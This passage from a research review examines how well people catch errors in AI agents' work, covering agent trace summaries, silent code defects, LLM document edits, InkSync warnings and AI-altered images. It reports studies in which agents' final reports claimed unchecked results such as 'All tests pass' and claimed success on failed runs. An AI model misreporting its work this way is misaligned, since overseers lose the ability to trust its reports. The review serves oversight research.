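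The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The counts of 12 and 1 give 13 successes after a failure, but 40% of 35 is 14. As an additional check, the researchers report p = 0.023 from Fisher's exact test. That test gives 0.027 for 12 of 24 and 0.023 for 13 of 24, so the correct count may be 13 of 24 rather than 12.

Concluding that vigilance rises after a failure and then fades has a more basic problem. If it faded, people should return to roughly their level before the failure, 39%, but the group with a correct task in between fell to 9%. The rate directly after a failure was 50%, only 11 percentage points above the earlier level, and chance could easily produce that difference. Most of the apparent effect therefore comes from the poor results of six people. The earlier level is also not a clean baseline, because half of the tasks behind it were in the second round, when participants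 had already met a visible failure in the first.

The idea is plausible, since successes can restore trust. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, had 326 people watch videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Seeing the robot fumble or freeze made them less willing to bet on it, and seeing it succeed afterwards restored their confidence. The bets measured what people expected of the robot, not how closely they watched it.

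One failure in that experiment was closer to a silent defect. In some videos, the robot smoothly picked up a reusable thermos and threw it away instead of the bottle. A failure can make people more careful only if they recognize it, and Violette and colleagues found that 42% of participants took this one for a success. Bets on the robot hardly changed.

### Time, typing, gaze and heart rate

Direct tests take up people's time, so it would be useful if software could infer from ordinary signals whether someone has examined an agent's work. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded many such signals, and the clearest was time spent on the task. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they did not.

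Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the longer time is partly a result of noticing the defect. The participants tested by Kaufman and colleagues had nothing to repair, and they still took longer when they identified an incorrect assertion (123 seconds) than when they accepted one (97 seconds). But a team could not simply set a minimum time for checking. The Billing task had the shortest average time, 6.1 minutes, and the highest success rate, while people spent 8.7 minutes on the Conflicts task and nearly all of them missed the defect.

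The researchers also examined 21 measures of typing and cursor movement. When participants resolved a defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they did not (p < 0.001). Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement showed no such difference. The researchers suggest that people were reading or thinking during the pauses. If so, software that measures engagement by activity would give the lowest scores to the people who were checking most carefully. But people may also pause because they are waiting for the agent or thinking about something else.

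The smart glasses recorded *fixations*, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, and *saccades*, the quick jumps between them. Participants made fewer fixations per minute in tasks where they resolved the defect (147 against 167, p = 0.042), but this apparently came from comparing different people. The 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another made about seven more fixations per minute in the task where they succeeded (p = 0.008). The fixation rates were also averages over a whole task, so they could not show whether anyone had looked at the faulty line. Studies of altered images have used gaze more precisely, by recording whether people looked at the part that changed.

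Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not differ reliably between the three conditions or between resolved and unresolved defects. The glasses' pulse sensor was too noisy to use. The watch data mainly showed that participants gradually became calmer over the session, probably as they got used to the laboratory.

A biometric signal that tracks performance in ordinary programming may stop doing so when an AI system writes the code. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) had 60 students complete one programming task with an AI assistant and one without. They scored the correctness of the finished code, not whether students noticed errors in it. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, was related to the score only when students worked without AI. Heart-rate variability did not differ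 between the two conditions. In the middle of the task, students who blinked more tended to write better code when working alone and worse code when using the assistant. Software calibrated on programmers working alone could therefore wrongly predict better code from frequent blinking when they use an assistant.

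## Summaries of an agent's steps: three studies of error finding

The programmers who missed silent defects could see all of the agent's code, because each task was a single short function. But an agent that works in a web browser may visit a dozen pages, and anyone who wants to know how it reached its answer has to read its trace or a summary of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether these traces and summaries help people find an agent's errors.

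Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Participants checked its answers and actions, such as a price or a food order. They did not share a file with the agent and had no earlier version to compare with its work, so the studies measured whether people judged a result to be wrong. The catch rates therefore can't be applied to diffs. The reading problem also applies to diffs, since someone returns after the agent has finished and has to work out from an account of the work what the account omits or what the agent assumed.

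### What people missed in the ordinary trace

Magentic-UI's ordinary trace shows the planned steps, each action and the reason for it, and short summaries of groups of actions, next to screenshots of the browser. In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks to run at once, so the researchers could see how people review an agent's work while their attention is divided.

One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got to the correct answer.

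The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in the state. The aquarium's website requires residents to tick a box, so the agent seems to have taken whichever path was easiest. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted such default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else, so their error counts leave out assumptions that could have cost a real family money.

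The trace itself could be wrong. One participant ordered a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which "kinda defeats the point," but decided to trust it anyway. A count of rejected answers would record this as a miss, even though the participant had noticed the problem.

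Most participants found the trace too long or repetitive. Many looked only at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. These participants would rarely catch an estimated ticket price, because it does not look unlikely.

### A flowchart, a cited explanation and a list of requirements

The researchers then tried three shorter formats:

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
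- The *citation* format was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, each with a box that was checked if the agent had met it, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand to test the formats before building software to generate them. The full trace was available beside each summary. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged three finished tasks in each format. Two of the three answers were wrong. Participants could call an answer correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to tell.

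| Format | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on correct answers | Mean time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 542 seconds |

The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages. Each format had its own three tasks, so differences between the tasks could have produced the seemingly clear order of the formats. For example, one wrong answer shown with the specification was that no gym within 200 meters of Tompkins Square Park in Manhattan offers classes before 7 a.m., which many people would doubt in any format. One wrong answer shown with the flowchart was a link to the wrong set of dog genome files, which most people would have no way to recognize as wrong.

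The scoring also differed between formats. "Insufficient information" counted as correct for some tasks but not others, depending on whether the first author thought it a reasonable reply. It counted for both wrong answers in the citation format, but for only one of the two in each of the other formats. A cautious participant could therefore score better with citations without understanding more.

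The numbers are also small. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the difference between the flowchart and the specification, and it treats the answers as independent although each person gave several. The times include thinking aloud and typing a reason, so a slow average may partly reflect talkative participants. To rank the formats, the researchers would have had to show each task in all three formats, to different people.

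The reasons people gave are more informative than the ranking. Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable." But a sensible plan can still fail in one of its steps. An agent asked for hikes that parents recommend, for example, should check the reviews for mentions of children. A flowchart that includes this step looks right even if the agent read the reviews badly. In the running example, a flowchart would show the agent opening the date function, correcting it and running the tests, which would give the teammate no reason to think of the settings file.

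Seeing the process still helped people in some cases. One participant caught an error because the flowchart had no step for checking whether the reviewers had children. Participants also felt lost when a format hid the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with citations. Reading the trace may explain some of the specification's longer review times, and perhaps some of its accuracy.

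Several people treated the mere presence of evidence as a reason to accept an answer. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence for every criterion they could think of. But a summary shows evidence only for the criteria it includes, so a missing criterion is hard to notice.

### Faster review with the same number of errors caught

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the ordinary trace. Each requirement now had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The assumptions were listed below the requirements. Clicking any item scrolled to the supporting passages and screenshots and highlighted them, and a link opened the original website.

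Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this combined interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced which set went with which interface. Participants had to answer yes or no, with a soft limit of five minutes per task, and could search the web themselves.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

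g = J × (average with the combined interface − average with the ordinary trace) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much values vary within the two groups. J corrects for small samples, which otherwise make effects look too large. For two separate groups, J is approximately 1 − 3/(4df − 1), where df is the total number of values minus two. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

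People found errors faster with the combined interface, which is the study's best-known result. They took an average of 270.8 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the ordinary trace and 229.6 seconds with the combined interface, a difference of −41.2 seconds. The pooled standard deviation is 61.7 seconds. There were 13 rejections in each condition, so df is 24 and J is about 0.97. This gives a g of −0.65, where the minus sign means the combined interface was faster.

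| Result | Ordinary trace | Combined interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts, all answers | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | not reported |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | not reported |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Time per answer, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
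| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than a g of 0.18 suggests. Based on counts again derived from the published averages, people caught exactly as many wrong answers with the combined interface as with the ordinary trace. The whole improvement, from 73% to 77%, came from two false alarms that participants raised with the ordinary trace and not with the combined interface, a difference that could easily be chance.

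Although the counts were equal, the study had only 12 people and four different wrong answers, so it could have missed a difference between the two interfaces that would matter to a team. A rough calculation that treats the verdicts as independent suggests that the combined interface could have raised or lowered the catch rate by about 28 percentage points.

The gain in speed is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero, and it covers only the errors that people caught. The 13 rejections with one interface may not involve the same tasks as the 13 with the other, so part of the difference could come from which errors people caught. Over all 48 answers, the gain was about 12 seconds per answer.

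The most worrying result is that people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the combined interface, by a little over one point on the seven-point scale. The interval for this difference only just excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors in each condition. It is also approximate, because the researchers calculated it as though every rating came from a different person, when the same 12 people used both interfaces.

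With the ordinary trace, people were on average much less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer (3.64) than when they rightly accepted one (5.05). A team could have used low confidence as a reason for a second check. With the combined interface, the averages were 4.82 for wrongly accepted answers and 4.71 for rightly accepted ones, which suggests that low confidence no longer helped identify errors. This comparison rests on the same few missed errors and needs repeating with more people.

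One likely cause is that the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met got a green check mark. They did this deliberately, since software that relied on the trace would make the same mistake, but it made some of the agent's errors more convincing. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Because they could search the web, many redid the task themselves, which may have evened out the results for the two interfaces.

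### Later comparisons

A later experiment with a different design produced much the same pattern. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and searches applied and the relevant parts highlighted. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the tool for four answers and an ordinary chat display with source links for the other four. They had the agent's step-by-step trace in both conditions. Participants had to submit the right answer, so the score measured whether they could correct errors as well as spot them.

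When people got the answer right, they took 130 seconds on average with the tool and 168 seconds without it, a significant difference (p < 0.001). They corrected a wrong answer in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it, which is not a reliable difference. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants, like people using the flowcharts, mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected steps and accepted the answer without examining whether it had carried them out correctly.

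The tool also found only 86% of the relevant pages in a separate test, so a person who relies only on it may never see the page that exposes an error. In half of the correctly answered cases, participants finished without leaving the tool.

Speed, accuracy and confidence may therefore not improve together. A summary that takes people straight to the evidence saves them searching if they were going to check anyway, but it doesn't help them think of evidence it leaves out.

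Showing people what the agent could have done differently may address that problem more directly. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, asked 48 people with some knowledge of statistics to estimate a relationship in a dataset, for example whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Participants then saw either one analysis by an agent or several, and gave a new estimate with the display hidden. Every analysis was defensible, but they differed in choices such as which variables to control for, and their results ranged from positive to negative. The researchers measured how far people moved toward an extreme result:

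weight of advice = (new estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

A score of 0 means a person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The score was 0.28 lower (uncertainty interval 0.15 to 0.41) when people saw several analyses. They also spent 138 seconds longer on the display and found it more demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three had no clear further benefit.

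The experiment was set up to reveal this effect, because the single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result. It also gave participants no wrong answers to catch. Its most useful result for the design of summaries is that only six of the 48 participants named a specific alternative variable or statistical model when asked what they would try next. People rarely think of the choices an agent didn't make, so readers can't be relied on to supply them when a summary leaves them out.

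Researchers are also trying designs for much longer runs. *Atlas* (2026) had 14 people review research runs that lasted 84 minutes on average, in a display that showed the directions the agent had ruled out or put off as branches. *AgentGUI* (2026) measured how quickly and accurately eight people, using two interfaces, answered 14 or 15 factual questions about each run. Such questions test more of what people understood than a single verdict does. But the run stays on the screen, so the questions share SPAM's weakness as a test of noticing.

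### What a summary has to contain

Agents' reports leave out most of what the agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final messages of coding agents with logs of their actions in 5,115 sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in 11. A report that covered every action would be as long as the log, so leaving actions out is a fault only when the reader needed to know about them.

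More troublingly, some reports from these sessions claimed results that the agent had not checked, such as "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had searched the test files but never run them. Also, the further an agent's actions departed from its stated plan, the more the order of events in its report resembled the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted actions into only six broad types and did not test readers. If the pattern holds, though, reports look most orderly when the work was least orderly, and participants in the Magentic-UI studies accepted wrong answers because the process looked orderly.

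Readers also cannot rely on the agent to report that it failed. *CURA* (2026) found that an agent operating a desktop computer claimed to have finished in 64 of 71 failed runs, and in 61 of them it mentioned no obstacle. A finished task also reveals little about what the agent assumed. When *AM-Bench* (2026) made a task's constraints vague or omitted them, agents' completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points.

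A reader can notice an omission or an assumption only if the summary lists it separately. The table shows how this would apply to the aquarium task and the running example.

| Content | Aquarium prices | Date fix |
|---|---|---|
| Each part of the request, marked as done, contradicted or not found | Youth ticket price: not found | Date function: fixed |
| Each assumption, with the alternative and what it would change | Youth price estimated; family assumed to live outside Washington, and resident prices would change the saving | Dates assumed to put the day before the month; the reverse order would change which dates are valid |
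| The evidence for each claim | The page with the adult price | The test run and its output |
| Anything done beyond the request | None | Retention period cut from 90 days to 30; older customer records will be deleted |

A summary needs an explicit "not found" label because readers can easily overlook an empty space. One participant in the comparison of formats preferred the specification because the flowchart and the citations didn't show that the agent had failed to find something. A summary also needs to show the alternative beside each assumption. "Used the standard ticket price" reads like a fact, and a reader has no reason to object until they learn that residents pay a different price.

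A list of requirements is built from the request, so it can reveal work that the agent skipped but not work that it added. For the date fix, the specification format would show a green check mark beside every requirement and omit the shorter retention period. The format would also help the delegator more than the teammate, who never saw the request. The last row of the table matters most for shared files, but none of these experiments tested it.

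The source of each entry in a summary matters as much as the choice of entries. In a shared project, software can take the list of changes from the diff and the test results from the test run, so neither depends on the agent's account. Web tasks have no diff, and the closest substitute is the pages the agent used. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent named a bar near a museum from general knowledge rather than from a web page. Their tool would have had no evidence pages to display, so the reader would know that the answer needed checking.

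Assumptions are the hardest entries to generate, because the agent may not recognize that it is making one. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' replies to vague requests into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and go ahead, and those that give no sign of noticing that anything is missing. Software can copy a stated assumption into a summary, but it would have to infer an unstated one. In the Magentic-UI studies, people wrote the lists of assumptions, so those lists may have been better than any a finished product would generate.

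## Edits to text and images: marked changes, warnings and gaze

A code reviewer can sometimes spot an extra edit by the file it is in. Extra edits are harder to spot in prose, because a change of meaning can be part of a grammar correction that alters the sentence anyway. Reviewers of prose edits may see each change marked, get a warning about some changes, or see only the finished text.

### What language models change in a document

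In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku edit 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. One prompt asked the models to revise the essay for grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons," so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits," which reverses the comparison. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a claim about production costs. The edit read smoothly, but its argument no longer made sense because it still concluded that America was not ready.

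It is less clear how often this happens. Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in meaning by having another model turn each essay into a list of numbers, much as Ogenrwot and Businge did with pull requests. They conclude that even grammar edits significantly alter meaning, but the prompt in their main analysis also included a human expert's feedback on the draft. That feedback covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so it may have led the models to change the content. Without the feedback, the average shifts for grammar edits were 0.010 to 0.013 on one such measure. With it, they were about three times as large for the two models that can be compared (0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini).

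These averages can't settle the question, because one reversed comparison may barely affect a whole essay's score. Someone would have to count the claims that changed. The paper's results for "minimal" edits are also weaker evidence than the name suggests, because that prompt told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length.

Models asked to correct text routinely mix necessary grammar fixes with changes of style unless the prompt restricts them, according to *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026). *CLFEC* (2026) measured unnecessary edits by giving models Chinese professional writing that contained no errors. DeepSeek-V3.2, combined with one method of looking up reference material, made 1.154 edits per 100 characters. For comparison, the reference corrections for passages with a mixture of language and factual errors needed 0.72 edits per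 100 characters. Each unnecessary edit gives the reader another change to check, even if it is harmless.

Errors can also accumulate when a model edits the same document repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with *DELEGATE-52*, a set of 310 simulated work assignments in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. Each edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in order of date. A perfect model would restore the original. After *k* edits, or *k*/2 of these round trips, the score is:

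score = similarity(original document, document after *k* edits)

The researchers wrote a separate similarity measure for each field. The one for recipes weights the ingredients at 40%, the steps at 40% and the tips at 20%, and it ignores a change from 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms. The table shows the three best of the 19 models they tested, with scores out of 100. A large failure is a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip.

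| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |

Laban and colleagues describe the average loss for these three models as 25% of document content. The figure is based on weighted points, so it does not mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Python code was the only field in which most models preserved the document almost perfectly. The results also date quickly. The tested version of GPT 4o, from November 2024, is 16 months older than GPT 5.4 and scored only 14.7 after 20 edits. Models released since the experiment may do better than any in the table.

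Large failures caused about 80% of the total loss, and most came after the first round trip, so a person who found no errors in the first two edits would have learned little about the next 18. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly corrupted it. Corruption can be harder to notice, because a recipe that lists 800 grams of butter instead of 200 still looks complete, while one that is missing an ingredient is shorter.

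The paper calls these errors silent, but no people reviewed the documents, so the experiment did not measure how many of the errors a reader would notice. The tasks also required more restructuring than correcting grammar does. A model that edits only one paragraph has fewer chances to damage a document.

### Marked edits, a warning and an audit

A text editor can make changes easier to see by showing each one in place and asking the writer to approve it. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) built *InkSync*, an early editor of this kind for GPT-4. They had surveyed 64 American office workers, and 17% said they copied the whole document when a chatbot returned a new version, which doesn't require comparing it with the old one.

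InkSync instead required the model to return a list of separate edits, each with the original words, the replacement, and a label for whether the replacement added new information. The editor underlined the affected text and colored the deleted and inserted words. Authors then accepted or dismissed each suggestion. Three further features addressed factual errors:

- *Warn:* if the model had labeled an edit as adding information, the menu said that the information was unverified.
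- *Verify:* the author could ask for search queries to check the edit, then open them in a search engine.
- *Audit:* a separate view of the finished document highlighted all the text that came from the model, in yellow if it added information and gray if not. The auditor could be someone other than the author.

The warning depends on the model's own label, which matched the researchers' labels on 97.5% of 200 edits that they judged without seeing the model's answers. But the label covers only added information, so it doesn't cover deletions that change a claim, such as removing "perhaps" from a student's conclusion. The audit view can't mark deletions either, because it highlights only text that is in the final document. In the running example, it could highlight the new "30," but an auditor would still need to know that the old value was 90.

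The first of two experiments compared InkSync's marked edits with a chat window that only described its suggestions. People edited faster with the marked edits. Their emails also averaged fewer language problems (11.6 against 12.8) and more tailored recommendations (5.5 against 4.3), but neither difference was significant. The experiment did not count how many unwanted changes people noticed with and without the marks.

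### How many inaccurate edits got through

The second experiment tested the warning, verification and audit. Thirty-five people adapted sales emails from a fictional travel agency to a customer and a destination (Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia). The researchers chose destinations that Americans were unlikely to know well. They secretly alternated between two sets of instructions for the model, one of which told it to introduce subtle factual errors. About half the suggested edits were therefore inaccurate, though the exact errors depended on what each person asked for.

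Each participant edited one email without the warning and verification features and another with them, then audited an email that someone else had edited. Each task lasted about five minutes. All suggestions appeared as marked edits, so the comparison measures only what the warning and verification features added to the marks.

| Condition | What the percentage counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
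| Editing without warnings or verification | Inaccurate suggestions kept out of the email | An average of 3.0 inaccurate suggestions per person | 23.4% |
| Editing with warnings and verification | Inaccurate suggestions kept out of the email | An average of 3.1 inaccurate suggestions per person | 43.5% |
| Editing with warnings and verification, followed by an audit | Inaccurate suggestions kept out of the email or marked as incorrect by the auditor | All inaccurate suggestions for these emails | 73% |

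The paper's introduction says that verification reduced the number of inaccurate edits people accepted by 44%, but the detailed results show a reduction of 26%, from an average of 2.3 without the features to 1.7 with them. The 44% appears to be the share of inaccurate suggestions that people kept out of the email when they had the features, rounded up from 43.5%. The difference between the conditions was still significant (p < 0.05), but even with a warning and a search tool, people let more than half of the inaccurate suggestions into the email.

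The 73% includes the 43.5% of inaccurate suggestions that the first person had already kept out, so the auditors themselves caught a smaller share. If the same rate applied to the audited emails, 56.5% of the inaccurate suggestions were left for the auditors, who caught about half of them, or 29.5% of the total. This is only an estimate, because the researchers chose emails for the audit that had at least five accepted edits, including both accurate and inaccurate ones.

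Time probably limited how many edits people checked. They received about six suggestions while using the features and checked an average of 2.1. Verifying an edit took 44 seconds on average, so checking all of them would have taken about four and a half minutes of a five-minute task. Office workers may have more time for a sales email, but they have less reason to suspect an error than people whose assistant is wrong half the time. If everyone did the tasks in the order the paper lists them, participants also had one task to discover that the assistant was unreliable before the warnings appeared.

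People can reject an inaccurate suggestion without noticing the error. For example, an author may dismiss a restaurant recommendation because the email is already long enough. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so the warnings may only have made people dismiss more suggestions, including accurate ones. The auditors' task tests judgment more clearly because they had to label each edit as verified, incorrect or uncertain.

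The auditors also resemble teammates more than most participants in studies of AI agents do, because they worked on a document that someone else had edited with a model. But their task was to check everything the model had written. A teammate who opens the same email to add a price might ignore the highlighting.

More recent research has asked what co-authors should see when someone else uses a model in a shared document. Joshi and Yeh (2026), in *Show Me Your Prompts!*, point out that Google Docs and Overleaf, a shared editor popular with scientists, show collaborators only the new text, as though a person had pasted it in. They had eight pairs of people write persuasive essays with four levels of disclosure:

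| Level | What the partner sees |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The new text only |
| Placeholder | A comment beside the new text that says "Generated by AI" |
| Details | A comment with the instruction given to the model and the original text |
| Everything | The same details, plus the writing of the instruction and the model's response as they happen |

The pairs preferred the details overall. All 16 people ranked the details first or second and "nothing" third or fourth. The details also suit a teammate who returns later, because they include the earlier wording and at least part of the reason for the change. A placeholder shows the teammate where to look but not what was there before, like the naval display that marked changed aircraft without showing how they had changed.

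These rankings measure what people like. Joshi and Yeh did not plant errors or ask participants what the model had changed, and partners watched each other write, so nobody had to catch up after an absence. Researchers could use their editor to test directly whether people notice changes, by planting the same changes at each level of disclosure and having a partner arrive after the writing is finished.

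### A draft with no earlier version

Marking changes requires an earlier version to compare with. A doctor who checks an AI-drafted reply to a patient has none, because the whole message is new. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that many primary care physicians are turning to such drafts to cope with administrative work and an influx of patient messages.

In a 2025 simulation, published as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues asked physicians to review draft replies to patient messages. The researchers had planted factual errors or harmful omissions in some of the drafts. Physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to the PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*

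The summary also says that most physicians did not correct the errors in the faulty drafts. If "missed" means that a physician left the error in place, the figure measures whether physicians acted on the error, and it may include some who saw the doubtful sentence and thought it acceptable.

InkSync's features would not help much here. Every sentence in a new message adds information, so a warning on each addition would cover the whole draft, and a harmful omission would get no warning. For example, if a patient mentions a symptom that needs urgent care and the draft replies only to a question about an appointment, the physician can notice the missing advice only by thinking about what a good reply would contain. Checking the draft against a list of the patient's questions and symptoms might help, just as a list of requirements can show which parts of a request an agent skipped.

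The physicians' figure of two-thirds falls between the 77% of inaccurate edits that InkSync users accepted without warnings and the 57% they accepted with them. This does not show that having an earlier version makes no difference, because the studies also differed in other ways. The physicians were checking drafts in their own field, while the InkSync users were checking facts about places they did not know. The physicians' figure also counts whole drafts, while the InkSync figures count single edits.

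### Looking at an altered image without detecting the change

A reader who misses an error in a message may have skipped the sentence or read it and found nothing wrong. Eye tracking can help tell these apart if researchers know exactly where the change is. The gaze averages from the 36 programmers lacked that detail. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) used this approach with pictures edited by an AI system.

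Fifty-nine people took part online. Each looked at 60 pictures, some unaltered and some with one object replaced, and judged whether AI had modified each one. The edits varied in size and in how well the new object fitted the scene. The alterations to one bedroom picture show the design:

| Size of edit | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Small (9.7% of the picture) | A dog becomes a cat | The dog becomes a toaster |
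| Large (33.8% of the picture) | A bed becomes a leather ottoman | The bed becomes a surfboard |

Participants saw only one version of each picture, whereas observers in the flicker experiment could compare two. A cat on a bedroom floor gives no sign that a dog used to be there, so participants could detect an edit only from a flaw in the image or an object that seemed out of place. The software checked the pictures for visible flaws and remade those that failed. A teammate who reads "30" in a settings file without the old value faces a similar task.

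Deng defined the altered region by the *mask*, the exact set of pixels the software was told to repaint. Deng also tried rectangles around the object, but these often missed the edited pixels entirely. Webcams recorded where participants looked, and Deng counted the region as looked at if a participant's gaze rested on it during the trial.

By this measure, participants looked at the altered region in 1,381 of 1,704 trials with altered pictures (81%). They appear to have judged the picture correctly in only 841 (49%). That count comes from Deng's analysis of response times, which used only correct trials and may not have included all of them.

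The paper does not report how often people looked at an altered region without detecting the alteration, but these totals give a range. If 841 answers were correct, 863 were wrong. People did not look at the region in 323 trials. If they answered wrongly in all of those, they gave the other 540 wrong answers after looking at the region. If they answered correctly in all of those, they gave all 863 wrong answers after looking. People therefore failed to detect the alteration in between 39% and 62% of the trials in which they looked at it. A researcher who counted every look as a detection would have greatly overstated how often people detected alterations.

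The 49% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Someone who guessed "altered" at random on half the pictures would do about as well. Participants also judged unaltered pictures, but Deng left those trials out of the analysis and did not report how often people called them altered, so readers can't calculate d′, as with the programmers' silent defects.

However, participants' answers depended on what had changed, so they were not simply guessing. An implausible object roughly doubled the odds that they would judge the picture correctly (p < 0.001). Someone who detected half of the plausible edits would therefore detect about 68% of the implausible ones. When participants had looked at the edited region, they were also less likely to miss an implausible edit than a plausible one (p < 0.001). The size of the edit had much weaker effects on both results, and neither effect remained significant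 after correction for the number of tests.

Size mattered more for where people looked. Their gaze spent an average of 15.5% of the time on small altered regions and 59.5% on large ones. Some of this is simple geometry, since a gaze that wandered at random would also land on a large region more often. Deng therefore divided the share of viewing time by the share of the picture that the region covered:

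attention relative to chance = share of viewing time on the region ÷ share of the picture it covers

On this measure, small regions attracted significantly more attention relative to their size than large ones. Plausibility had no significant effect. Deng concludes that size determines whether an edit captures attention, and plausibility determines whether people then recognize it as fake.

The evidence for the second stage is stronger than for the first. The software replaced objects such as the dog, which people would probably have looked at anyway. To show that the edit attracted their attention, Deng would have to compare how long people looked at the same region in the altered and unaltered pictures. Webcams are also less precise than laboratory eye trackers, so some looks recorded as landing on a small region may have landed beside it. The study had 59 participants, and Deng describes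 it as pilot-scale.

The plausibility result is more relevant to shared work, where an agent's unwanted edits usually look reasonable. A retention period of 30 days, like the cat, looks plausible. Drawing a teammate's eye to the number may not be enough, because they may see no reason to question it. Showing the old value beside the new one should make plausibility matter less, since the two differ however sensible the new one looks. Deng's experiment didn't test this, but it could easily be extended to do so by showing some participants the original picture as well.

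Deng also trained a model to generate eye movements for a picture and tested whether they could predict which edits people would look at but miss. The predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the real rates, compared with 0.48 for a simple formula that used only the size and plausibility of the edit. One proposed use is to highlight the parts of a picture that people are likely to overlook. Another is to exempt edits that attract little attention from AI-use labels, so that people see fewer unnecessary warnings. This exemption might suit a photograph from which someone has removed a stray object, but in a shared project it could leave the edits that most need a label without one, because an edit can be both easy to overlook and harmful.

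## Questions asked after the work is done: recall and comprehension of AI-written code

Recall probes are questions that people answer from memory after the work is over, so unlike freeze probes, they don't interrupt it. They test whether someone remembers anything about an edit, whereas eye tracking can show only that they looked at it. Researchers have recently asked such questions of programmers who used AI systems to write code, but few of the questions were about changes.

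### Four ways to ask about one edit

The table shows how an experimenter could ask the teammate in the running example about the shorter retention period.

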